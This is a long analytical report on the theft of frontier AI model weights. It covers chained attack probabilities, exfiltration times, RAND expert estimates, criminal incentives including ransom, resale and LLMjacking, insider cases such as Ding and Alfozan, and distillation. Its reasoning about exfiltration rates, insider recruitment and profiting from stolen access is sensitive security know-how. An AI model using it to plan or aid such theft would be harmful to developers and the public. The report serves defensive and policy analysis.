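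Attempts probably aren't independent, though. Suppose half of all companies have a weakness that lets an attack through 40 percent of the time, and the other half don't have it at all. The average chance is still 20 percent, but ten attempts on one randomly chosen company would now succeed about 50 percent of the time, not 89, because no number of attempts will work on a company without the weakness. A failed attempt may also alert the company, which makes the next one harder. But attackers learn from their failures, and one who would be satisfied with any frontier model can move on to another company, so repetition helps that attacker much more than one who needs a particular model.

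Chaining steps together has the opposite effect. Suppose a theft takes three steps: tricking an employee, turning that person's access into access to the weights, and getting the file out. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success (a strong score of 4), the chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

The steps may not be independent. A company that is careless about one thing is often careless about others, and an attacker skilled enough for the first step is probably skilled enough for the next. A 70 percent chance of success at each of the three steps could therefore mean an overall chance anywhere from 10 to 70 percent. It would be 70 percent if the same operations succeeded at every step. If no operation failed at more than one step, the three 30 percent failure rates would add up to 90 percent, leaving 10 percent of operations to succeed.

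An attack that requires several steps to succeed is much more likely to work if the attacker has more than one route for each step. If an attack has three steps and one route for each, with a 70 percent chance per route, it succeeds about 34 percent of the time. With two independent routes per step, at least one works 91 percent of the time, and the whole attack succeeds about 75 percent of the time. States and crime syndicates have similar chances with many individual methods, so a state's main advantage is probably that it has more alternatives when one fails.

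If a company cuts an attacker's chance of success at each of three steps from 70 to 40 percent, the chance of completing all three falls from 34 percent to about 6, because the chances multiply. However, a defence that covers only some routes may just push the attacker to another. RAND groups the routes into nine categories and notes that extra investment against hacking doesn't make up for a gap in protection against bribery or physical entry.

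### Getting the file out

A thief also has to move the weights, and their size gives the defender an advantage that it doesn't have with a password or a research idea. Copying the 2-terabyte model used as an example earlier would take about 4.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer would be easier to hide among ordinary traffic, but it would take 18.5 days, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

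This limit matters less in data centres, which often have faster connections. At 10 gigabits a second, the copy would take under half an hour. Storing the weights at half a byte each before copying them would cut any of these times to a quarter. An insider or intruder who can connect a storage device to the right machine may not need the network, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Microsoft's accidental exposure involved 19 times that amount of data.

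For side channels, however, size determines what an attacker can steal. At an assumed rate of 1,000 bits a second, the model would take about 500 years to leak, while a typical 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. An attacker who stole the key through a side channel would still need another way to copy the encrypted file.

Because the weights file is so large, a company could cap the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold it. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this. Some thought a cap would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously harm that work.

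### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about what weaker attackers could do. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about attacks that involve physical entry, suppliers, wiretaps or recruiting people. Side channels and large stocks of zero-days were especially divisive. Few academics study most of these methods and few attackers use them, so a typical security professional may never have seen them. Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the AI-specific attacks. There was also growing agreement that insiders are a serious danger.

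Experts disagreed sharply about what could stop the strongest states. Some believed that the protections RAND recommends against crime syndicates and insiders would be enough to stop anyone. Others believed that no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. When opinions are this far apart, a middle score may match almost nobody's view. The OC5 column is therefore the least reliable part of the table, even though its numbers are the highest and look the most certain.

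RAND thinks its estimates are more likely to understate the threat than to overstate it, because states probably have methods that outside experts don't know about, new methods will appear, and the most advanced operations rarely become public. RAND also assumes that the state is foreign and working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government, if that government were willing to use its intelligence services at home.

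These are good reasons to expect surprises from OC4 and OC5, but less so from the weaker categories, whose methods are well known. The scores also assume a poorly defended victim, which pushes them in the other direction. RAND doesn't estimate how far the two effects cancel out, and there is no obvious way to work it out from public information. RAND also marked seven vectors, including social engineering and all the AI-specific ones, as likely to change very quickly, so their 2024 scores are the most likely to be out of date.

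### The second group of experts

In May 2025 RAND asked 20 experts similar questions about stealing algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI models. Ten met in San Francisco for two days and ten took part remotely. RAND also interviewed eight experts to understand their reasoning. Three of the 20 had expertise in human intelligence, a larger share than in the group of 32 experts consulted about weights, which included two insider specialists.

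Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the participants consistently named human intelligence as the most important threat. The participants worried about bribery and planted employees, but also about staff who accidentally give away secrets in casual conversations, at social events or in conference talks. The resulting list has 44 attack vectors. The six new ones include drawing information out of people in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and learning secrets from former employees.

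The two studies differ on how feasible it is for weak attackers to steal secrets through people. For weights, all five human-intelligence vectors scored 1 at OC1 and OC2. For insights, the experts rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level, from amateurs upwards. Much of the difference arises because someone can reveal an insight, but not a file of weights, in conversation. The listener needs enough knowledge to recognise what is valuable, but no budget or hacking skills.

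The experts thought amateurs could also steal insights by other routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software from suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to mistakes on the defending side, which even an unskilled attacker can exploit. In the study of weights, however, tampering with a company's software was among the attacks that scored only 1 for amateurs.

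Part of that contrast may come from how RAND collected the answers. In 2025 the experts judged whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, and RAND converted their combined answers into a five-point scale. A 5 seems to mean that nearly all of them considered the attack possible, not that it has an 80 percent chance of working. If every expert gave an amateur a one-in-ten chance of success and called the attack feasible, it would score 5 in 2025 but 1 in 2024. The 2025 study is therefore good evidence of which threats worry specialists, but weaker evidence of how often those attacks succeed.

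The experts' backgrounds also affected their answers. In 2025 some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio emissions were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may have seen operations that the others haven't, or they may be used to protecting secrets that attackers try harder to steal than an AI company's. Because the relevant cases are mostly classified, outsiders have little basis for choosing between these explanations.

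## Would criminals or terrorists try to steal weights?

Some criminals have the skill to steal weights, but most could earn more with less effort from other things AI companies hold. Since late 2025, attackers have broken into several AI companies and their suppliers, mostly taking source code, customer data and login credentials. The data compromised at one of them, the hosting company Fireworks AI, included model weights, though probably not a frontier model's. Hackers who act for fame or on principle are harder to predict, because they don't need a buyer. Terrorists are unlikely to steal weights themselves, because they could much more easily download a model that somebody else had published.

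### Ransom and sale

Nobody has publicly reported a ransom demand over a frontier model's weights, so any price is a guess. The nearest comparison is the drug company Novo Nordisk, which allegedly refused to pay $25 million to a gang called FulcrumSec, Information Age reports. The gang claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data, including drug formulas, hundreds of thousands of records on patients, doctors and employees, and AI models that the company had trained. It later released what it said were 30 of those models and 70 datasets, according to Paubox, an email security company. If the gang's claims are true, criminals are already stealing and publishing AI models, but they took these along with many other kinds of data.

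Patient records give an extortionist leverage that weights don't. The victim usually has to notify the people affected, and may face lawsuits from them and fines from regulators. Personal data also stays sensitive for years, whereas a stolen model loses most of its lead over free ones within four to eight months. A ransom demand can be weak when the stolen material is freely available. Hackers copied code from the software company Grafana Labs and threatened to release it, but the code was already open source and Grafana refused to pay, according to The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code*.

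An AI company might still pay a lot to keep an unreleased model private, especially one that could be dangerous without safeguards, but the gang would have to get the weights first. Suppose it could make $1 million from ordinary victims in the months that an attack on a frontier developer would take. If it had a 5 percent chance of getting the weights, and the developer then had a 25 percent chance of paying, the ransom would have to be $80 million to earn the same on average. These figures are invented. A gang that failed to get the weights could still demand money for whatever else it found, which gives it a reason to attack an AI company but not to keep going until it has the weights.

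Such a theft would also attract attention that most gangs try to avoid. In 2021, a ransomware attack by the gang DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. The US Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom, and the gang announced that it was closing. The US government would probably treat the theft of a frontier model at least as seriously.

Selling the weights avoids negotiating with the victim, but few buyers could make full use of them. A company that bought them would risk prosecution, and the developer might recognise its model in the buyer's product. An intelligence service has less to fear from the courts, but it may prefer to steal the model itself, and a gang has no way to make it pay. (North Korea, whose state hackers steal to fund the government, is a separate case.)

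The only public price for an AI developer's secrets is very low. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for around $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The asking price was a thousandth of the demand to Novo Nordisk. Mistral said the code wasn't from its core repositories, so the price is weak evidence of what frontier weights would sell for, but it does suggest that the group had no rich buyer waiting.

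### Using the model, or renting it out

A criminal could keep a stolen model and use it without restrictions, but this would add little to fraud. Free open-weight models can already write convincing messages in many languages, and a swindler's profits depend more on finding victims and moving money than on having the best model.

Hacking is a better reason to steal weights. Running one copy of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would cost about $140,000 over four months. A gang could cover this cost by selling or using a single valuable zero-day that the model found. It would gain most from a model whose hacking abilities are well ahead of any open model and whose developer keeps them from ordinary customers. But the gang would need people who could check the model's findings and turn them into working attacks.

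The gang may not have to pay for the hardware either. Criminal and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own AI models at the victims' expense, according to *FT* (2026), LB.ua's Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. So a lack of chips is less of an obstacle than it would be if the gang had to rent them, at least until the victim notices.

The last option is to charge other people to use the model. Criminals already sell access to commercial AI models without stealing any weights, by stealing companies' passwords or access keys. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one such service, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Someone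 supplying Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

A gang running a similar service from stolen weights could cover its hardware costs only if most subscribers were idle at any given moment. At the rent assumed earlier, one copy of the model costs about $34,500 a month and can answer 100 people at once, so it would need 575 subscribers paying $60 a month to cover the hardware. If no more than a tenth of subscribers were waiting for an answer at any moment, the copy could support 1,000 of them and bring in $60,000. But unlimited use at a low price will attract customers who run automated agents around the clock, and the copy could support only 100 of them, bringing in $6,000.

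So the gang might make a small profit if its subscribers were light users, but a reseller of stolen keys has almost no hardware costs and gets each new model as soon as customers do. Demand for stolen access is also growing. Average underground prices for accounts with products such as Gemini and Claude more than doubled during 2026, according to Google research reported by SecurityBrief US. Resellers' main problem is that victims cancel the keys. Some sellers therefore promise a free replacement if an account stops working, LB.ua reports.

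The developer's filters and monitoring usually still apply to a stolen account, so it is a good substitute for weights if the user wants cheap computing, but a poor one if the user wants answers that the developer blocks.

### What attackers have taken from AI companies

Recent breaches fit this account of criminals' incentives fairly well. In November 2025 an intruder copied a dataset from Mixpanel, which supplied analytics to OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*, OpenAI said the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and similar details of users of its developer platform, but no passwords or payment details. OpenAI found no evidence that systems outside Mixpanel were affected, so the intruder doesn't seem to have had access to the weights. ITPro does not identify the attacker.

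In April 2026 Mercor, which provides training data to large AI companies, confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A supplier like Mercor has no obvious need to hold its customers' weights, although its data may show what those customers are training their models to do.

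A month later, TeamPCP attacked Mistral and got closer to the work of building models. Attackers had hidden password-stealing code in hundreds of software packages that programmers download. One of those packages infected a Mistral developer's device, and the group took about 5 gigabytes of code, which it said Mistral used to train, adjust, test and deploy models. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that Mistral denied any compromise of its hosted services, user data or research environments. If that is right, the group got some know-how but probably no weights.

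The same campaign infected two OpenAI employees' systems. OpenAI said those employees had access to a limited set of internal code repositories, and that the attackers obtained some login credentials. CNews did not report any stolen weights. The attackers seem to have gone after any software developer they could infect, without singling out either AI company, which makes it more worrying that they got into both.

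Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, is the important exception. It suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports the company's account in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A well-known, financially motivated criminal group carried out the first attack and took billing information and access credentials. In the second, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks listed model weights and datasets among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, describes "partially created artificial intelligence models" and links them to the first breach.

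None of these accounts names the models or their owners. Since Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, the weights were probably versions that customers had adapted with their own data, which would make the theft similar to the one at NovelAI. Still, criminals who break into a hosting company can evidently access weights, so a developer that let such a company host its frontier model would depend on that company's security as well as its own.

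Later events suggest that somebody valued the credentials more. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks an access key. An attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, some of which contained further passwords and keys, and then moved through more of Cursor's systems, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. On 29 October the attacker placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's online marketplace. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that as many as 5,000 developers may have received the copy, which tried to give the attacker lasting access to their computers. Programming errors stopped it from working on many machines, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. The security company Wiz counts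 the incident among a series of attacks meant to steal credentials.

Criminals could contribute to a theft of weights without wanting the weights themselves. Google's researchers found that some groups that trade in stolen AI access only break in, then hand the access to others who make money from it. A group that got into an AI engineer's laptop could sell that access to a state that wanted the model. The group would be paid quickly and would never have to move a terabyte-sized file, find chips to run the model or negotiate a ransom. This looks like the most practical way for an ordinary criminal to profit from frontier weights, although there is no public evidence that it has happened.

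### Hackers who would publish the weights

A hacker who wants attention doesn't care whether the theft pays. Nevo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that less capable attackers usually act for money or "for the lols", and that amusement is a surprisingly common motive. Posting a famous company's unreleased model would earn a hacker a lot of prestige among other hackers. Someone else might post it because they believe powerful AI should belong to everyone.

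The main obstacle is a lack of skill. Banerjee considers it very unlikely that many weak attackers could reach a leading company's weights, unless AI makes attacking much easier than defending. RAND's estimates are broadly consistent with this for lone amateurs, but some groups are more capable. A group like Lapsus$, which got into Microsoft and Nvidia, could plausibly get into an AI company too, though getting from an employee's account to the weights might be much harder.

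Open-weight models weaken the ideological motive a little, since anyone who wants a free and powerful model can already have one, but they don't weaken the wish to embarrass a company. A thief who starts out wanting money may also end up publishing the weights. TeamPCP threatened to publish if nobody paid, and FulcrumSec apparently did publish. An extortion gang has to carry out such threats sometimes or future victims will ignore them, so a developer that refuses to pay a ransom for its weights should expect to see them online.

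### What terrorists could do with an unguarded model

The fear is that a small group with its own copy of a frontier model could ask it for help with a biological weapon, without a filter blocking the request or a company noticing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

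How much models appear to help depends on what researchers measure. In a trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet. In a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, published in early 2026, novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. Most of those with access also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If a determined group can get around a commercial model's safeguards, it has less reason to steal one, although the developer might still detect the group's activity.

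In a tougher test, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt the laboratory steps involved in making a virus, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core steps, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A separate analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, and today's are considerably better. The trial is good evidence that advice from those models alone didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a current model.

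The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why that distinction matters. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993 it infected nobody, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. A capable model might spot mistakes that a group like this misses when making a biological weapon. The most dangerous user of an unguarded model is therefore probably a group that already has some scientific skill, which few terrorist groups have.

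Such a group would have little trouble getting the hardware to run stolen weights, since the two rented servers in the earlier example would be enough. But it could also use those servers to run a comparable open-weight model without stealing anything.

Better software helps more directly with an attack on infrastructure than with a biological attack, because no laboratory is needed. But attackers who get into an electricity company's office network still have to understand the equipment that controls the physical system and how to make it fail. Sandworm, the group behind the best-known attacks on Ukraine's power grid, worked for the Russian state. AI could reduce the expertise required, but a terrorist group able to steal weights from a frontier company would already have most of the hacking skill it wanted from the model. The theft would make more sense for a group planning a biological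 attack, since hacking skill doesn't help with biology, but that group would need rare expertise in both fields.

A group that can't steal a model's weights can still use them if someone else publishes them. Suppose that 50 groups would like to use an unguarded model for mass violence, but only one of them is capable of stealing it. If that group steals the model and keeps it to itself, the other 49 still don't have it, but if a teenager or an extortion gang publishes the model, all 50 can download it. A developer worried about terrorism should therefore worry at least as much about thieves who would publish the weights as about terrorists who would steal them.

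The published model would give terrorists an advantage only until an equally helpful open-weight model appeared, which could take years if open-weight developers left dangerous biology out of their training data.

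## Would employees or rival companies take them?

Employees who work with a model's weights already have access that an outsider might spend months trying to get, so insiders are probably the most dangerous attackers apart from intelligence services. But in the two best-documented cases at leading developers, one engineer took documents and another allegedly made audio recordings, and there is no public evidence that either took weights. Rival companies mostly have safer ways to catch up, such as hiring each other's staff or training their own models on the answers a competitor's model gives.

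### What access replaces

A researcher who loads the model for work every day can skip every step of an outsider's theft except the last, moving the file out unnoticed. In the earlier example of a three-step theft, that raises the chance of success from about 34 percent to 70 percent. The researcher also knows which of the many saved versions is worth taking and what normal activity looks like on the machines involved.

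Most employees don't have this access. A product engineer or an accountant has only a working account, a badge and colleagues who trust them. Those may still be very useful to a criminal gang or an intelligence service, which can supply the technical skill the employee lacks.

Insiders are at a serious disadvantage because the company knows who they are. If it keeps good records of who opened the weights file, it can narrow a theft down to a few people, most of whom have homes and families nearby. So stealing weights makes most sense for an employee who expects nobody to notice, plans to leave the country or no longer cares about the consequences.

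The risk depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a 1 in 5,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one tries is about 18 percent. With 50, it is about 1 percent. The leading AI companies have quickly added thousands of employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

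### Why an employee might do it

A case at Twitter, in which the alleged motive was money, shows how a government can use a technology company's staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* summarises a 2019 indictment that accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, received $300,000 and a luxury watch, according to the criminal complaint as reported by Courthouse News. A jury convicted him in 2022, and the court originally sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

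Bribing a senior AI researcher would probably cost much more than bribing a data centre technician. Suppose the researcher would lose $5 million in shares if caught, and sees a 20 percent chance of that happening. The bribe would have to be at least $1 million to cover the expected loss, before counting the risk of prison, and $1 million is the entire budget of an operation in RAND's crime syndicate category. The technician has much less to lose, and may be able to get physically close to the weights.

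People who want a new job or their own company have more use for know-how than for weights. An engineer can apply a former employer's designs for years, and the new employer may never learn where they came from. A stolen model is hard to show to anyone and soon loses its value.

An employee with a grievance might publish the weights to hurt the company, since they are its most valuable file. Another might publish them out of a belief that everyone should have access to powerful models. An employee who thinks the company is reckless would more likely leak documents, since publishing the weights would spread the danger they were worried about. None of these people needs a buyer or a foreign contact, so a company that looks only for unexplained money or suspicious travel could easily miss them.

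An employee might steal weights for another country out of loyalty or because its government coerced them, and the two cases call for different responses. A loyal agent will try to stay hidden, but someone whose relatives are under threat may badly want help, and might ask the company for it if doing so wouldn't automatically end their career. Employees without foreign ties can also be blackmailed. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses companies' security, told the Journal that spies may look for personal secrets to use against employees.

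Motives also change after a company has hired someone. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider threats, said companies traditionally verify people's identity and then trust what they do, which misses threats that develop later. The Ding case supports him. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files three years later, so no background check at hiring could have found the theft.

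### How outsiders recruit or place someone

OpenAI warns its staff about a spy who brings a child to a playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own, and gradually starts asking about work. It also tells staff that outsiders may offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them, and Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings, Mint reports. The warnings show what the companies fear but are little evidence of how often such approaches happen.

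A recruiter can usually start by inviting an employee to give a talk, do paid consulting or interview for a job, all of which give the employee a natural reason to discuss their work. Accepting money for harmless information makes it harder to refuse the next request. Legitimate employers also use interviews and consultants, so the employee may not know who is really asking. But a recruiter who wants weights eventually has to ask for something that is obviously a crime.

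An attacker could also try to get its own candidate hired. RAND's experts thought that criminals could often bribe staff but that only states had a realistic chance of placing someone. Placing someone is also slow. If a candidate needs 18 months to be hired and gain access to the weights, the best model at the start of the operation will be obsolete by the end. But a spy who stays can steal later models too, which suits a patient intelligence service much better than a gang that needs to be paid.

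A spy could more easily get a job with a supplier or contractor than as a researcher. OpenAI tells employees to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. A cleaner can photograph a whiteboard or plant a device, but still needs a technically skilled partner to reach the weights.

Companies can require two people to approve sensitive actions, but this fails if both are in on the theft. *Indictment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, alleges that three people conspired to steal trade secrets. It also includes twelve counts of theft or attempted theft and one of obstruction. An indictment does not establish guilt.

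### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding, also known as Leon Ding, came to the United States from China in 2010 to study for a master's degree and became a lawful permanent resident in 2021. He worked at Google on the infrastructure of its supercomputing data centres.

Linwei Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The original indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and a later version more than 1,000. The Wire China puts the alleged total at over 1,200 documents and more than 14,000 pages, containing 105 trade secrets.

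The files described how Google builds and runs the computers that train its models. They covered its own AI chips, called TPUs, systems built from graphics processors, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Nobody could use the files to run a Google model, but they could help a company with enough chips and engineers train its own models more efficiently.

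Ding seems to have understood this. Around June 2022, a young Chinese technology company called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later joined its investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. A company document he circulated that November said "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either company. While he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at work. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

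Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US Defense Department official, told The Wire China that other cases had involved similar behaviour, but "not quite as blatantly". When the US Department of Justice announced Ding's arrest in March 2024, it accused him of trying to go into business with Chinese competitors. He first faced four counts of trade secret theft. Prosecutors later added three more, along with seven counts of economic espionage, which requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

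In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but upheld the seven for trade secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023.

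On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. CafeF's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* gives different figures for the payments, and reports that prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

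In August the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). In September he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions may be fair, since Ding copied files steadily for almost a year but doesn't appear to have had much of a plan for using them. The first description is more worrying for Google. An employee with no apparent training as a spy took more than 1,000 confidential files from one of the world's most technically capable companies and kept his job for at least another seven months.

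His success doesn't show that he could have taken weights. A thousand documents may total a few gigabytes, hundreds of times less than the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example, and many engineers need to read design documents. But if an employee can upload confidential files to a personal account for a year without being stopped, slowly copying a larger file isn't obviously impossible.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

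Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. In autumn 2026 staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. The Justice Department said someone had installed it around 28 September, wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Staff found it two days later. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) includes security footage that, according to its caption, shows Alfozan planting a device on 5 October, so the published dates don't quite match.

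OpenAI said it had identified Alfozan after examining the device, and it reported the matter to the FBI. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The company said it had seen no sign that anyone had taken model weights.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. FBI director Kash Patel said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology, but the complaint doesn't accuse Alfozan of espionage.

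Prosecutors argued that the OpenAI staffer should stay in jail because the Saudi government was supporting him and he might flee. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his whole bond and had booked a flight home for his wife and baby. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors also said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared the consulate's offer to a blank check and refused bail on 19 October.

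His lawyers offered innocent explanations for much of this. They said his wife had to leave by 12 October because her permission to work in the US had ended, and that he was about to start parental leave. He had been a permanent resident since 2020 and expected to become a citizen soon. Prosecutors had also pointed to electronic devices in his home, which the lawyers said monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. An earlier lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that he was not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state.

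In November prosecutors said they had found more evidence, including hundreds of audio files, dozens of them recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September. He had allegedly uploaded some to Dropbox, used AI to transcribe them and sorted them by date. Prosecutors also found photographs of a confidential document about a partnership, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

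Shortly before the next bail hearing, however, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of spying or trade secret theft by Alfozan, or of his working for a foreign state. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade secret material on Alfozan's computer. That doesn't show that he stole it, since an engineer may well have company secrets on a computer for work.

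The next day prosecutors asked the court to put him back in custody, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Nobody has shown in court that Alfozan planted the device or, if he did, why. If the charge is true, the case is an example of an insider getting around the limits of his access. An engineer on the product team may have no permission to read research files or attend executive meetings, but he can walk into a conference room. People discussed technical research, product plans and business strategy in the room, so a recorder there could capture insights useful to a rival or a government, though not the weights themselves.

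### What departing staff take with them

Lawsuits between American developers also concern files and know-how. Mint reports that Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI.

xAI also sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, alleging that it had poached employees and stolen source code. In early 2026 Judge Rita Lin said she was inclined to dismiss the complaint in full, while giving xAI the chance to amend it, as reported in Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Her tentative view was that xAI hadn't provided enough facts to support its claim that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used its secrets.

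An employee can take files without the new employer asking for them or knowing about them. The new employer can also benefit without receiving any files, because someone who has spent three years training frontier models remembers which approaches worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive ones failed. California, where many of these companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Hiring an experienced researcher is therefore a legal way to get much of what a thief would want, although the researcher is still not allowed to pass on a former employer's secrets.

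### Why a rival company would rarely want the weights

A leading American developer already has a frontier model, so a competitor's weights would give it at most a temporary improvement. It couldn't simply merge them into its own model, because the two models would normally have different architectures. It could study the weights or train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, but it would have to hide where the results came from.

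A rival company would find it hard to keep a theft secret, because employees who knew about it could report it. If 50 employees know and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing the theft in a given year, the chance that it comes out within a year is about 39 percent. The owner of the weights could then sue and force the company to hand over internal messages, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges. The company couldn't easily destroy the evidence, since that could be another crime.

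The potential loss is also far larger than the cost of training a model. OpenAI and Anthropic are each expected to seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion when they go public. If a scandal took 2 percent off a $1 trillion valuation, shareholders would lose $20 billion.

These reasons apply much less to a company that American courts can't reach, especially if its own government would protect it. They are also weaker for a company close to failure, which has less to lose. Nor do they rule out an ambitious researcher bringing a rival's weights to a new employer without telling it. Still, for an established company with customers and investors in the United States, weights are probably the most dangerous of a competitor's secrets to possess, because there is no plausible innocent reason for having them.

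### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, gives a competitor some of the benefits of stealing weights without a break-in. For tasks such as programming and mathematics, the competitor can check the stronger model's answers automatically and train only on the correct ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work, which provides a training signal even when there is no single right answer.

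In 2026 Anthropic accused operators tied to the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this. It said they had sent its models about 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 accounts. China denied the accusation. If Anthropic's figures are right, the average account sent only about 1,150 queries. A busy programmer might send that many over a few months, which suggests why someone would spread the queries over so many accounts.

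If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the campaign would have produced 28.8 billion tokens of training text, which would have cost roughly $720,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of developing a leading model. The buyer would also have run little risk of anyone going to prison. Distillation usually breaks the developer's terms of service, but the law on it is much less settled than the law on stolen files.

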